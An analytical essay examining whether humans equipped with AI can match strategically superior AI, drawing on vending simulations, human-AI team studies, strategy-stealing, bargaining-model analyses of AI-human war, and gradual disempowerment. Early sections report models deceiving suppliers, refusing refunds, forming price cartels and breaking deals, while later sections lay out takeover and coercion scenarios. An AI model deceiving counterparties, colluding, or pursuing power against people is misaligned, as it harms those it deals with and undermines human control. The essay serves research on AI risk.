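Running a business requires both forecasting and acting. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model manage a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Later, with newer models and better tools, the shop broke even or made a profit in most weeks.

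Andon Labs also built a longer simulation, which Epoch AI describes in *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and has to cope with hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000.

In a competitive version, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same busy street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This isn't directly comparable to the $63,000 estimate, which was for a machine without such rivals. All three models made money for a year without supervision. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon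 sold below it.

Cheating hasn't reliably increased earnings. In an earlier competition, Claude Opus 4.7 invented quotes from other suppliers and refused every refund, but still earned less than GPT-5.5, which paid all its refunds. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs but performed poorly, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the model justified its misconduct to itself. A simulation that stops after a year also overstates the benefits of such tactics, because agents never face lawsuits or lost customers in later years.

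Andon Labs has also tested agents called Luna and Mona in real shops. Distill Intelligence reports that Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor (a few thousand dollars) in sales and accepted a loss on one event to gain exposure. It can take years to find out whether such a loss was a good investment.

These trials show that agents can now pursue one aim for a long time without losing track of it, which they often failed to do in 2025. They show much less about how well agents plan far ahead, because an agent that orders too many crisps finds out within weeks and orders fewer. Running a vending business for a year mostly takes a series of short plans. Agents this capable haven't existed long enough for anyone to watch one carry out a five-year strategy.

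### Planning without seeing far ahead

A good strategist may need only a distant aim and a long series of short plans, with forecasts that are good until the next correction. If errors double every day but the planner takes a new measurement every three days, the error never exceeds eight times its starting size, whether the plan lasts a month or a decade.

Barak and Edelman direct their argument mainly at what they call "three-dimensional chess", elaborate strategies whose steps make no sense until the last one succeeds. An AI that revises its plans has little need for such strategies. They could answer that people with AI tools can revise their plans just as well. Some decisions, such as an invasion or a merger, also can't be revised, and the limits on foresight apply fully to those.

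A planner can also make the future easier to predict. An airline that buys next year's fuel at a fixed price doesn't need to forecast the price of oil. A company can lobby legislators instead of just trying to predict whether they will pass a law. GPT-5.6 Sol was trying something similar when it proposed a minimum price, since a rival that kept to the deal would have been easy to undercut. But fuel contracts and lobbyists cost money, so this reply works best for a planner that already has resources, which brings the argument back to premise 4.

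The third reply is that a strategist only needs to foresee more than its rivals do. As in the earlier model of repeated bets, a small edge can be enough over many contests, but there is time for only a few when each takes years. A side that wins each contest with probability 0.55 has an 84 percent chance of winning most of 101 contests, but only a 57 percent chance of winning most of three. A person or a government may make only three such long-term decisions in a generation. An AI with many copies could pursue a hundred long plans at once, if it had the money to fund them all.

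An AI has to find only one long-range strategy that works, as one reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected. But it would also have to recognise that strategy in advance or be able to withstand failed attempts.

Unpredictability hampers people's plans for keeping control of AI as much as an AI's plans for taking it. The human plans depend on how fast AI improves, which forecasters have been unusually bad at predicting. In the summer of 2026, Alexander reports, the top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year at 5 percent. OpenAI published its proof for one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September.

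## People who use AI themselves

Most experiments on strategic skill set an AI against people working without AI, but a real company or government would use its own AI systems. This is the main reason to doubt premise 4, the claim that people's resources, institutions and own AI tools do not make up for an AI's greater skill.

### A human boss with AI engineers

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage, because both firms can have equally good engineers and, in their view, extra intelligence helps little in setting long-term strategy.

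Barak and Edelman call an AI "short-term" if it produces work that people can judge when it is finished, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A "long-term" AI plans and carries out strategies over years. To take control, long-term systems would have to be more powerful than future people equipped with short-term AI. They doubt that long-term systems will become that powerful, because they expect short-term systems to provide most of AI's benefit. Engineers may also be able to extract useful parts from a long-term system. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, borrowed ideas from AlphaZero without adopting its method of learning from wins and losses. Barak and Edelman concede that training on short tasks might accidentally produce an AI with long-term goals, but they think this is easier to avoid than giving a long-term AI the right goals.

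The two kinds of AI have become harder to tell apart since 2022, because agents can now pursue a year-long aim through a series of short plans, as they did in the vending simulation. But the argument can still hold, as long as keeping a person in charge costs the firm little.

Human approval may cause a larger relative delay as AI gets faster. Suppose each step of a project takes the AI engineers ten days, and the chief executive needs one more day to approve it. The human-led firm takes 10 percent longer than the all-AI firm. If better AI cuts the engineering to one day and approval still takes a day, the human-led firm takes twice as long. Approving only every tenth step would bring the delay back to 10 percent, but a mistake could then go through nine more steps before the chief executive reviewed the work.

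### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) presents a version of the objection that doesn't depend on any limit to foresight. Christiano considers a world in which a misaligned AI controls 1 percent of all resources and people control the rest. He assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much. People could then divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and each could do what the AI does. Each group should expect as much influence as the AI, so people would keep 99 percent of the influence. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

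The name comes from a proof about games such as tic-tac-toe. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too, since an extra mark never hurts the player who has it. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

Christiano's argument concerns flexible influence, such as money, which people can use however they later choose. They need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they will want in the long run. He regards the assumption as a plausible default, but lists eleven ways it could fail.

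Suppose people start with 90 units of resources and a rival AI with 10, and both grow by 10 percent a year. After 30 years, people have about 1,570 units and the rival about 174, so people still hold 90 percent. Now suppose the rival grows by 12 percent a year. After 30 years it has about 300 units, or 16 percent of the total. It draws level when 10 × 1.12^t = 90 × 1.10^t, which gives

t = ln 9 / ln(1.12/1.10) ≈ 122 years.

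A century gives people a long time to notice the problem and respond. But if AI made both sides grow ten times as fast, at 100 and 120 percent a year, the rival would catch up in 23 years. A small difference in growth is therefore harmless only if growth is slow or people correct the difference.

### What copying requires

The argument holds only if five things are true. People's AI tools must serve them and be as good as the rival's. People must be able to check the tools' advice. The best strategies must not favour whoever is most ruthless, and people's need for things like food and safety must not hold them back too much.

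Christiano considers the loyalty of the tools the most important of these. If every very capable AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips. Even people with 99 percent of the resources would strengthen their opponents by spending them on such AI. He also worries that some people will give resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Premise 4 therefore depends partly on premise 5, because people can't rely on misaligned tools to offset anything.

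Unequal access to AI already costs people money. In Anthropic's office market, goods sold for an average of $18.63 when the stronger model represented both buyer and seller, and $24.18 when it sold to the weaker model. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that buyers with weaker agents lost money to sellers with stronger ones. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes this as a shift from contests between people to contests between their agents.

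Unequal access matters even if people as a whole keep most of their resources. In the example above, suppose half of people's 90 units belong to owners whose AI is too weak to keep up, while the other half grows as fast as the rival's 10. People's combined share would fall only from 90 percent toward 45/55, or 82 percent, but the owners with weaker AI would eventually hold almost none of it.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two proposed remedies, but says an easy solution is unlikely: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that let an agent deal only with agents of similar ability. Both remedies need someone to run the market and enforce its rules, so they would do little against a burglar or an invading army.

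Some strategies work only for a party that is willing to cause a disaster. Christiano imagines a group with 1 percent of the world's resources that threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. Those who hold the other 99 percent can't copy this, because carrying out the threat would destroy everything they care about. An AI might likewise threaten people with an engineered plague that could not harm it, though the AI would depend on power stations and networks that people could threaten in return. One reader raised the simpler problem that the smaller party could kill everyone else, especially if nobody knew it existed.

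Christiano has no firm view on how serious such threats are. Crime gives some reason for hope. Kidnappers use a method that most people refuse to use, yet they seldom end up running countries, because the majority pays for police and punishes them. This defence requires the majority to find the culprit and survive the first attack. Neither is certain against an AI that can hide, so this condition seems much less secure than equal access, which people can at least improve by sharing tools.

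### The cost of staying alive

People also have to spend some of their money on living, while an AI might invest everything it earns. This difference alone could produce the growth gap in the example. Suppose both sides have equally good AI and earn 12 percent a year on their wealth, but people spend 2 percent of their wealth each year on living. Their wealth then grows by 10 percent a year and the rival's by 12 percent, so the rival catches up after 122 years.

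The result is very different if living costs stay fixed. At the start, people spend 2 percent of 90 units, or 1.8 units a year. They could cover that by setting aside 15 units to earn 12 percent a year. Their other 75 units would then grow as fast as the rival's 10, and people would keep 75/85, or 88 percent, of the resources devoted to growth. Christiano similarly expects the AI's greater concern for the future to give it a one-time advantage, which people might recover by taxing savings. This expectation is right if people's spending stops rising with their wealth, but so far it has kept rising.

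Human minds are another weak point. If an AI does whatever its owner wants, a rival can benefit by changing what the owner wants. Christiano notes that people could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but many would refuse to live that way. AI already changes people's opinions more effectively than expert persuaders do, so this is a real disadvantage. A rival AI may also be open to manipulation, but its owner or designer can isolate it without depriving a person of company.

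### Checking advice one could not have produced

Barak and Edelman argue that people can use a superior adviser because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Discovering quantum mechanics took scientific revolutions, but undergraduates now learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. A good AI adviser would explain how each decision improves something people can measure. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share.

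Alternatively, an AI chief executive's strategy might have no short explanation, just as the only justification for sacrificing a queen in chess may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman distrust this kind of "three-dimensional chess" and doubt that a sensible board would follow it blindly. But if such a strategy worked, a human-led firm would have to either trust the AI or forgo the strategy.

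Wei Dai objected in the comments on Christiano's essay that people can't copy a strategy they can't understand, and that an AI that has to defer to its user's mistakes will lose to one that doesn't. Christiano replied that users don't have to choose the strategy themselves. They could tell an AI to make them money and make sure they stay in control of it. This answers the point about understanding, but Christiano acknowledged later in the exchange that users may be unable to tell whether they are in control.

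Experiments on people checking AI output have had mixed results. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people reviewing requests for court judgments against defendants who had not responded. People working alone did worse than the AI on every legal requirement, but with its help they generally did better than either alone. They followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes. These reviewers had definite requirements to check, which generals and chief executives seldom have.

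*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, where a human check ought to be most valuable. The better of two kinds of AI help raised people's accuracy from 43.5 to 60.9 percent on the questions the AI had got right. On the questions it had got wrong, where people needed to correct it, they showed no significant improvement.

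### When a person adds to an AI

A person who advises or overrules an AI may improve or worsen its performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23), where g is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

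Teams of people and AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for spotting fake hotel reviews and for classifying pictures of birds.

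The pattern also appeared with an early chatbot, in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), in which doctors diagnosed cases with or without GPT-4. But *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams succeeded when their human members knew much less than the AI. People could consult two AI systems while answering questions, and the teams scored higher than they would have by knowing in advance which AI to trust on each question.

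| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Answering questions | Just over a third | About three quarters (better AI on each question) | 81.7% |

Better AI has not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The −0.35 comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Without outliers, it shrinks to −0.20. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models were probably well behind the best ones of late 2026.

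Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This finding was exploratory, so it doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. But it fits the history of chess, where people helped engines only while people were better at some part of the job.

### Why good advice can go to waste

In theory, a rational human-AI team never does worse than its better member, because it could always follow that member's answer. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) examines why real teams fall short of this. One cause is that people treat an AI's advice as new evidence even when it is based on information they already have.

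Suppose a scan puts the odds that a patient has a disease at 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A doctor reads the scan correctly, then hears the same odds from an AI that has seen only the same scan. A doctor who treats the AI's answer as independent evidence will multiply the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 percent, and be overconfident, because the AI added no new information. In the paper's mathematical model, a more capable AI can even make a team less accurate. In its experiment, GPT-4o did better alone than with a person, while a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, was close to the point where a person's help stops being useful.

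A person's corrections can also start to do more harm than good as the AI makes fewer mistakes. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A person corrects half of its ten mistakes but wrongly overrules one in thirty of its right answers. The team gains five answers and loses three, for a score of 92. If a newer AI gets 99 right and the person does the same, the team gains half an answer on average and loses 3.3, so it scores about 96, which is worse than the AI alone. This person helps only while the AI is wrong more than about 6 percent of the time. To remain useful, they would have to overrule it less often, or only when they have information it lacks.

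*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes that people's ability to learn how to use AI is critical. This is hopeful for premise 4, since people can get better at weighing advice without becoming smarter than the adviser. But the gain may be modest, as it was for the debaters who trained with the AI that had beaten them.

### Advisers and delegates in a negotiation

Nearly all of these experiments involve questions with a right answer, and no opponent. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help in bargaining, using the game in which three people trade coloured chips. Each of 243 participants played three games, with the same AI model in a different role each time. As an adviser, it recommended a move that the person could change. As a coach, it commented on the person's own plan. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the person couldn't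 veto it. Participants could also ignore the AI on any turn.

People liked the adviser best, with 44 percent choosing it for future games compared with 19 percent for the delegate. But groups with access to the adviser did hardly better than groups without AI, which achieved 54 percent of the largest possible gain. Groups with access to the delegate did 8 percentage points better than those without AI, but after a correction for testing three roles at once, this difference could be due to chance.

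Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter". The AI's proposals created more combined gain than people's own, but people ignored or changed them, often towards cautious one-for-one swaps that seemed fair. Time pressure may have contributed, since each turn lasted 60 seconds and the AI used about ten of them. People also played much of the delegate games themselves, making 186 of the accepted proposals while the AI made 160. Still, groups with the delegate did at least as well as all-AI groups had in simulation.

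When some players delegated, the others also did better, because they received better offers. Like the earlier trial of this game, the experiment measured cooperation, so it supports the equipped-humans objection only where interests partly coincide. In a zero-sum contest, softening every aggressive move would help the other side.

### Using AI and depending on it

People use an AI, rather than depend on it, if they can notice when it fails and could manage without it with losses they can bear. For example, a company is using an AI if its lawyers read the contracts the AI drafts. If the lawyers retire and nobody replaces them, the company has become dependent on the AI, even though it may sign the same contracts and make the same profits for years.

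Two tests could reveal the difference, which a contest score won't show. The company could switch the AI off for a week and see what stops working. It could also mix some bad advice in with the good and count how often people accept it. The court reviewers would have done fairly well on the second test. Counting how often people overrule an AI is less informative. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, people improved the results even though only 7.7 percent of final answers differed from both AI systems' suggestions. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that experiments lasting an hour can't show whether people lose their skills over several years.

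Dependence weakens the offset in premise 4, because a resource is worth less if someone else can withdraw it or turn it against its user. An AI supplier could raise its prices, cut off a customer in a dispute, or lose control of its own model. The Tlaxcalans thought they were using the Spaniards, but this stopped being true once the war ended. People can reduce the risk by using several suppliers and keeping some staff who can do the work without AI, though a rival that skips these precautions will save money. If whole institutions become dependent, people may be unable to take decisions back, which is the second route in premise 5.

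### When the human side is mostly AI

People could respond to stronger AI by always keeping their own side, including its AI, ahead. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* holds out little hope for this, because AI systems would probably copy many of people's improvements, but it acknowledges that new tools raise human strategic ability. Crowdfunding, for example, suddenly let people coordinate in ways they couldn't before. One reader of the essay thought that the first agents with good strategic reasoning would have only a limited advantage, because people would be using many other AI capabilities by then.

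Christiano argues that people can keep up with AI by copying it, while the essay argues that AI can keep up with people by copying them. Both can be right. If each side copies everything it can, the outcome depends on the advantages that the other side can't copy. People's advantages now include legal rights, other people's trust, and possession of most of the world's land and weapons, while an AI's may include speed and a willingness to act without human approval.

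The word "outmatched" still has a clear meaning in such a contest. It compares how well each side can expect to do with the resources it has, and people's resources include any AI that works for them. A government with excellent AI might therefore not be outmatched by a rogue system, even if no human in it contributed any ideas to the plan. But that result would depend entirely on its AI staying loyal, and would not be evidence of its officials' skill.

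Two comparisons are needed. The first, between people using AI and a rival AI, shows whether the human side is outmatched. The second, between people using AI and the same AI working alone, shows whether the people still improve its performance. If they don't, competition rewards firms and armies that leave people out, even while people using AI are beating the rival AI. People may still have a reason to be involved, just as a client who adds nothing to a lawyer's skill still decides what the case is for.

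## Losing contests and losing control

Even if AI systems outmatched people at everything, people could still get what they want from them, as a client does from a lawyer who knows far more law. Premise 5 covers what would turn being outmatched into a loss of control.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes much of the literature for leaving "control" undefined. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can control their own future without controlling an AI. They can also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if faulty AI systems halted food deliveries for months, people would fail at one of their most basic goals.

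People could lose control by three routes:

- AI systems with opposed aims could defeat them.
- A few people could use obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
- People could hand over decisions bit by bit, because those who do so outcompete those who don't.

Premise 5 as first stated covers opposed aims and handover but leaves out domination by a few. An AI that helps its owner seize a country isn't misaligned, because it serves the person it is meant to serve. The premise has to include this case because most people would still lose control of their future.

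### Catastrophe with and without strategic skill

In their October 2026 analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki list five properties that could let an AI system do great harm on its own: strategic competence (which is close to strategic skill), capability at the task, autonomy, access to the outside world, and persistence over time.

A catastrophe doesn't always require strategic competence. An AI that runs a power grid could cause a disaster through a single error. Thousands of organisations that rely on the same model could make the same mistake at once. A person with harmful aims could also get dangerous help from an AI with hardly any autonomy.

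Strategic competence is not enough either. An AI that can read a database but not change it has few ways to act on a brilliant plan, although it could still mislead the people who read its reports. Safeguards may stop the AI, and survivors may be able to rebuild even after a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki call an outcome existential only if it is permanent: extinction, irreversible collapse, or a lasting loss of human influence.

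Their framework splits the probability of such an outcome into two parts:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe),

where Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome after a catastrophe. They give no estimates, but invented numbers show how it works. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent, Q is 80 percent, and the chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe is 3 percent, the total is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.03, or 5 percent. More than half of this risk comes from futures with no disaster to alert people. Evidence that AI wins battles or breaks into networks says little about that part.

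### Why opposed aims need not lead to war

Two sides with opposed aims can still prefer a deal to a fight. Political scientists use the bargaining model of war to explain why most conflicts of interest stay peaceful. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to AI systems that have goals opposed to people's, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humanity.

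Suppose people and the AI side are in conflict over 100 units of resources. War would destroy 20 of them and give the winner the other 80. If the AI side has a 30 percent chance of winning, it can expect 0.3 × 80 = 24 units from war, and people can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56. Because peace would save the 20 units, both sides would do better than war with any deal that gives the AI side more than 24 units and less than 44. If the AI side now holds only 10, it would rather fight than leave things as they are, but people could offer it another 20 and keep 70, which is more than they could expect from war.

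In general, if p is the AI side's chance of winning and d is the share of resources that war destroys, the AI side needs at least p(1 − d) to accept peace, and people need at least (1 − p)(1 − d). These shares add up to 1 − d, which always leaves a share d to make peace worthwhile.

Such a deal may leave the weaker side with very little. If the AI side were 99 percent sure to win and war would destroy only 1 percent of the resources, it would demand at least 98 percent of them. Goldstein excludes such cases, comparing them to people stepping on ant-hills. Bargaining therefore protects people only while they can still inflict heavy losses in a war, as they can for now because of their physical head start.

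### How a peaceful deal can fail

Each side bargains according to its own estimate of its strength. Suppose war would destroy 20 of the 100 units to be divided, and the AI side puts its chance of winning at 60 percent while people put theirs at 70 percent. The AI side will demand at least 48 units and people at least 56, for a total of 104, which is more than there is to divide. A deal becomes impossible once the two estimates add up to more than 1/(1 − 0.2), or 125 percent. If war would destroy half of the units, the limit would be 200 percent, and even two sides certain of victory would have nothing to gain by fighting.

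Goldstein expects people and AI to disagree widely about who would win a war between them. Benchmark scores don't translate into odds of victory, there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and each side has a reason to bluff. People may also refuse to believe that software could beat them. Even the UK AI Security Institute was surprised by how quickly AI compromised the hardest simulated network it had designed.

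A rapid shift in power can prevent a deal even when both sides know exactly how strong they are. Suppose a human side and an AI side must divide 100 units of resources now and another 100 later. The AI side has a 10 percent chance of winning a war now but a 90 percent chance later. War destroys a fifth of the resources in both rounds, and whoever wins a war now takes what is left in both.

| People's choice | Units now | Units later | Total |
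|---|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Keep the peace, with the AI side free to renegotiate later | At most 100 | At most 28 | At most 128 |
| Keep the peace, with the AI side bound to a split of 80 to 20 | 80 | 80 | 160 |

The binding agreement is best for people, and it gives the AI side 40 units, compared with the 16 it could expect from a war now. But nobody can enforce it. In the second round the AI side could expect 72 units from fighting, so it would no longer accept 20. People can foresee this and attack first, and the AI side can foresee that attack and may strike even earlier. If the AI side's later chance of winning were only 50 percent, a deal would still be possible without a binding promise, and people could get up to 160 units from it. Large, sudden jumps in capability are therefore the most dangerous. Goldstein compares this situation with Israel's 1981 attack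 on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

Some deals would themselves shift power. If people and an AI bargain over whether the AI may improve itself, or whether people may keep an off-switch, the side that concedes will be weaker in every later negotiation.

A war that does start may also be hard to limit. Human enemies have often managed to spare cities or avoid using poison gas, partly because both sides had the same things to lose. Goldstein gives an example in which both sides get 4 units from a limited war and 1 from a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. AI systems may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

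### Making peace more likely

Goldstein proposes measuring the abilities that matter in war, limiting how fast AI improves, and giving AI systems more in common with people. For example, AI systems could have their own territory, such as Antarctica, or a published list could match each human city with a computing cluster of equal value. He also suggests letting AI systems own property, make contracts and take part in democratic politics, so that they would have more to lose by fighting.

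Several of these remedies could backfire. Better measurement reduces disagreement about who would win, but it might also show people that they are about to be overtaken, which is when they would attack in the two-round example. A territory would give hostile AI systems the safe base they lack today. Property would make peace more valuable to them, but they could use the proceeds to grow stronger and then demand better terms. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post sympathetic to legal rights for AI, concedes that granting such rights in response to signs of misalignment seems risky and would probably be very unpopular.

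Slowing capability growth is the remedy that best fits the model, because it reduces the shift that makes promises worthless. It also gives people time to find out how strong the other side is.

### A few people with the best AI

Would-be dictators have always needed other people's help. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders or let a rebellion succeed.

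Suppose a plot to seize power needs 10,000 participants, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 22,000 (0.999^10,000). If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 100 people, that chance rises to about 90 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real conspirators influence one another, but they show how much protection people get from being needed in large numbers.

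Power could also become concentrated without a plot. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a rough but detailed reply to Kulveit and colleagues, describes how, once human labour has no value, income goes to the small fraction of people who own capital, and governments have less reason to care about everyone else. The reply treats coups as the greater worry because they would concentrate power even more. It offers the guess that a future in which everyone loses power, even though developers have successfully aligned AI, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

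For most people, the only change this route requires in premises 1 to 4 is who is outmatched. They would lose to other people with better AI, and they would need AI of the same quality to copy those people's strategies.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think that even the most powerful people could lose control without any AI trying to take it. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because these systems needed people to function.

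People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyers earn money through useful work of their own. Pay for labour has been around 60 percent of American output for over a century. States have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to provide schools and extend the vote. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite instead. Cultures have needed living members, so beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear.

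AI would weaken all of these ties if it could replace people in most roles. Competition would favour firms and armies that don't wait for human approval. Employers also face taxes and safety rules for human workers that don't apply to machines. As people come to expect automation, they have less reason to spend years learning a skill, which leaves employers more dependent on AI. A destructive ideology could also keep spreading through AI systems after it had ruined its human followers.

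The process could begin well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. The work of such teams will displace that of people working alone if the teams are more efficient, even if they express human values less faithfully.

Fixing one of these systems may also put more strain on another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. This would make up for lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the state would then depend on it, and the government could ignore them without risking its revenue.

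Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI may own, but they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them.

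### Owners, voters and faithful advisers

The most obvious reply is that people own the AI systems and the companies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all the income they produce goes to their owners, and if they do earn wages, people can tax them. Owners also don't need to understand a business to profit from it. In a forum discussion of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, posted under the same title, a commenter had little idea what their shares were doing but noted that public companies still mostly serve their shareholders.

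This is a good answer to the claim that lost wages alone would leave everyone powerless, but it applies much less to the many people who own little. Owners also need their property to keep its value and legal protection while the economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but in an economy without wages they would have nothing to fall back on.

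Votes and laws could protect people without property, as long as officials and police, or the machines that replace them, carry out what voters decide. But formal authority can lose its force. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, though the king has no say in how the government spends it. The monarchy lost that power through a civil war and a revolution, so the example doesn't show that rulers give up control without noticing.

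AI could also help people keep control. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and keep pace with other machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether leaders with truthful, superhuman advisers would let a disaster happen. Only a few governments and companies lead in AI, so they might be able to coordinate once their advisers had warned them. This is the strongest reply, but it assumes that developers can build truthful advisers and that people will choose them over flattering ones. Even leaders who understood the danger could fail to agree on who should give up what.

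Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the organised opposition that such changes usually provoke. He is right that societies rarely head towards ruin without resistance. But opponents need leverage. A strike, for example, hurts an employer only if the employer needs the workers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions serve people, opposition will be most effective early, before people lose their economic importance.

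### Would people still have work?

Another reassurance comes from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Each should specialise in the work for which it gives up the least. Suppose a machine and a person can produce the following in an hour:

| | Reports | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI machine | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

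The machine gives up ten reports for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only half a report. The person should therefore do repairs, even though the machine is five times as fast at them.

But the principle doesn't determine how much the person will earn. A machine can make two repairs, the person's hourly output, in a fifth of an hour, and nobody will pay the person more than that machine time costs. If machines rent for $50 an hour, the person can earn up to $10 an hour. If machines become so plentiful that they rent for $1 an hour, the person can earn at most 20 cents an hour, or $2 for a ten-hour day.

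Now suppose that the land needed to feed one person could instead power 20 machines, and that each machine can pay 25 cents an hour for its share of the land. Together they can pay $5 an hour, or $120 a day. The person still has a job and a comparative advantage in repairs, but can't outbid the machines for the land that grows their food. Someone who owned the land could live on the rent without working.

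Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the general case. Its author puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at roughly 1 in 3, and within 100 years at 2 in 3. The argument uses a standard formula for an economy's output,

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c,

where A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AI), K is capital such as factories, W is land, and a + b + c = 1. Wages equal the extra output from one more worker. If labour and capital both grow k-fold while land stays fixed, wages are multiplied by k^(−c).

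With c at 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital would only halve wages, and technology that doubled productivity would cancel the loss. Wages would fall much further if AI labour multiplied before people could build factories and railways to match. With a at 0.6 and capital fixed, a thousandfold increase in labour would cut wages by 94 percent. The argument that wages would fall in the long run depends on technological progress eventually slowing, after which land and energy would limit growth.

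*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* observes that, so far, new kinds of human work seem to have appeared faster than machines have replaced old ones. Some physical work may also remain human for a long time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from an economic model in which wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. If moving around and handling objects take far more computing than reasoning, people could keep that work and a lasting share of income. But nothing in economics guarantees it. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses, which still work in entertainment but are far fewer than before the car.

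Low wages wouldn't necessarily mean poverty. Epoch AI stresses that people could live well on dividends, welfare or charity. Their standard of living would then depend on ownership and politics, and very little on their skill at work.

### Outmatched and better off

If AI systems reliably do what people want, people could benefit from being outmatched by them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. A government that relied on aligned AI might prevent a pandemic that its own officials would have missed. Its citizens would gain control by Chin and colleagues' definition, because they would achieve more of their goals.

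People could also become richer while their share of the world's wealth fell. If total wealth grew a hundredfold and their share dropped from all of it to a tenth, they would be ten times richer. They wouldn't have more land, though, so they might still need laws to stop machines from outbidding them for homes and farms.

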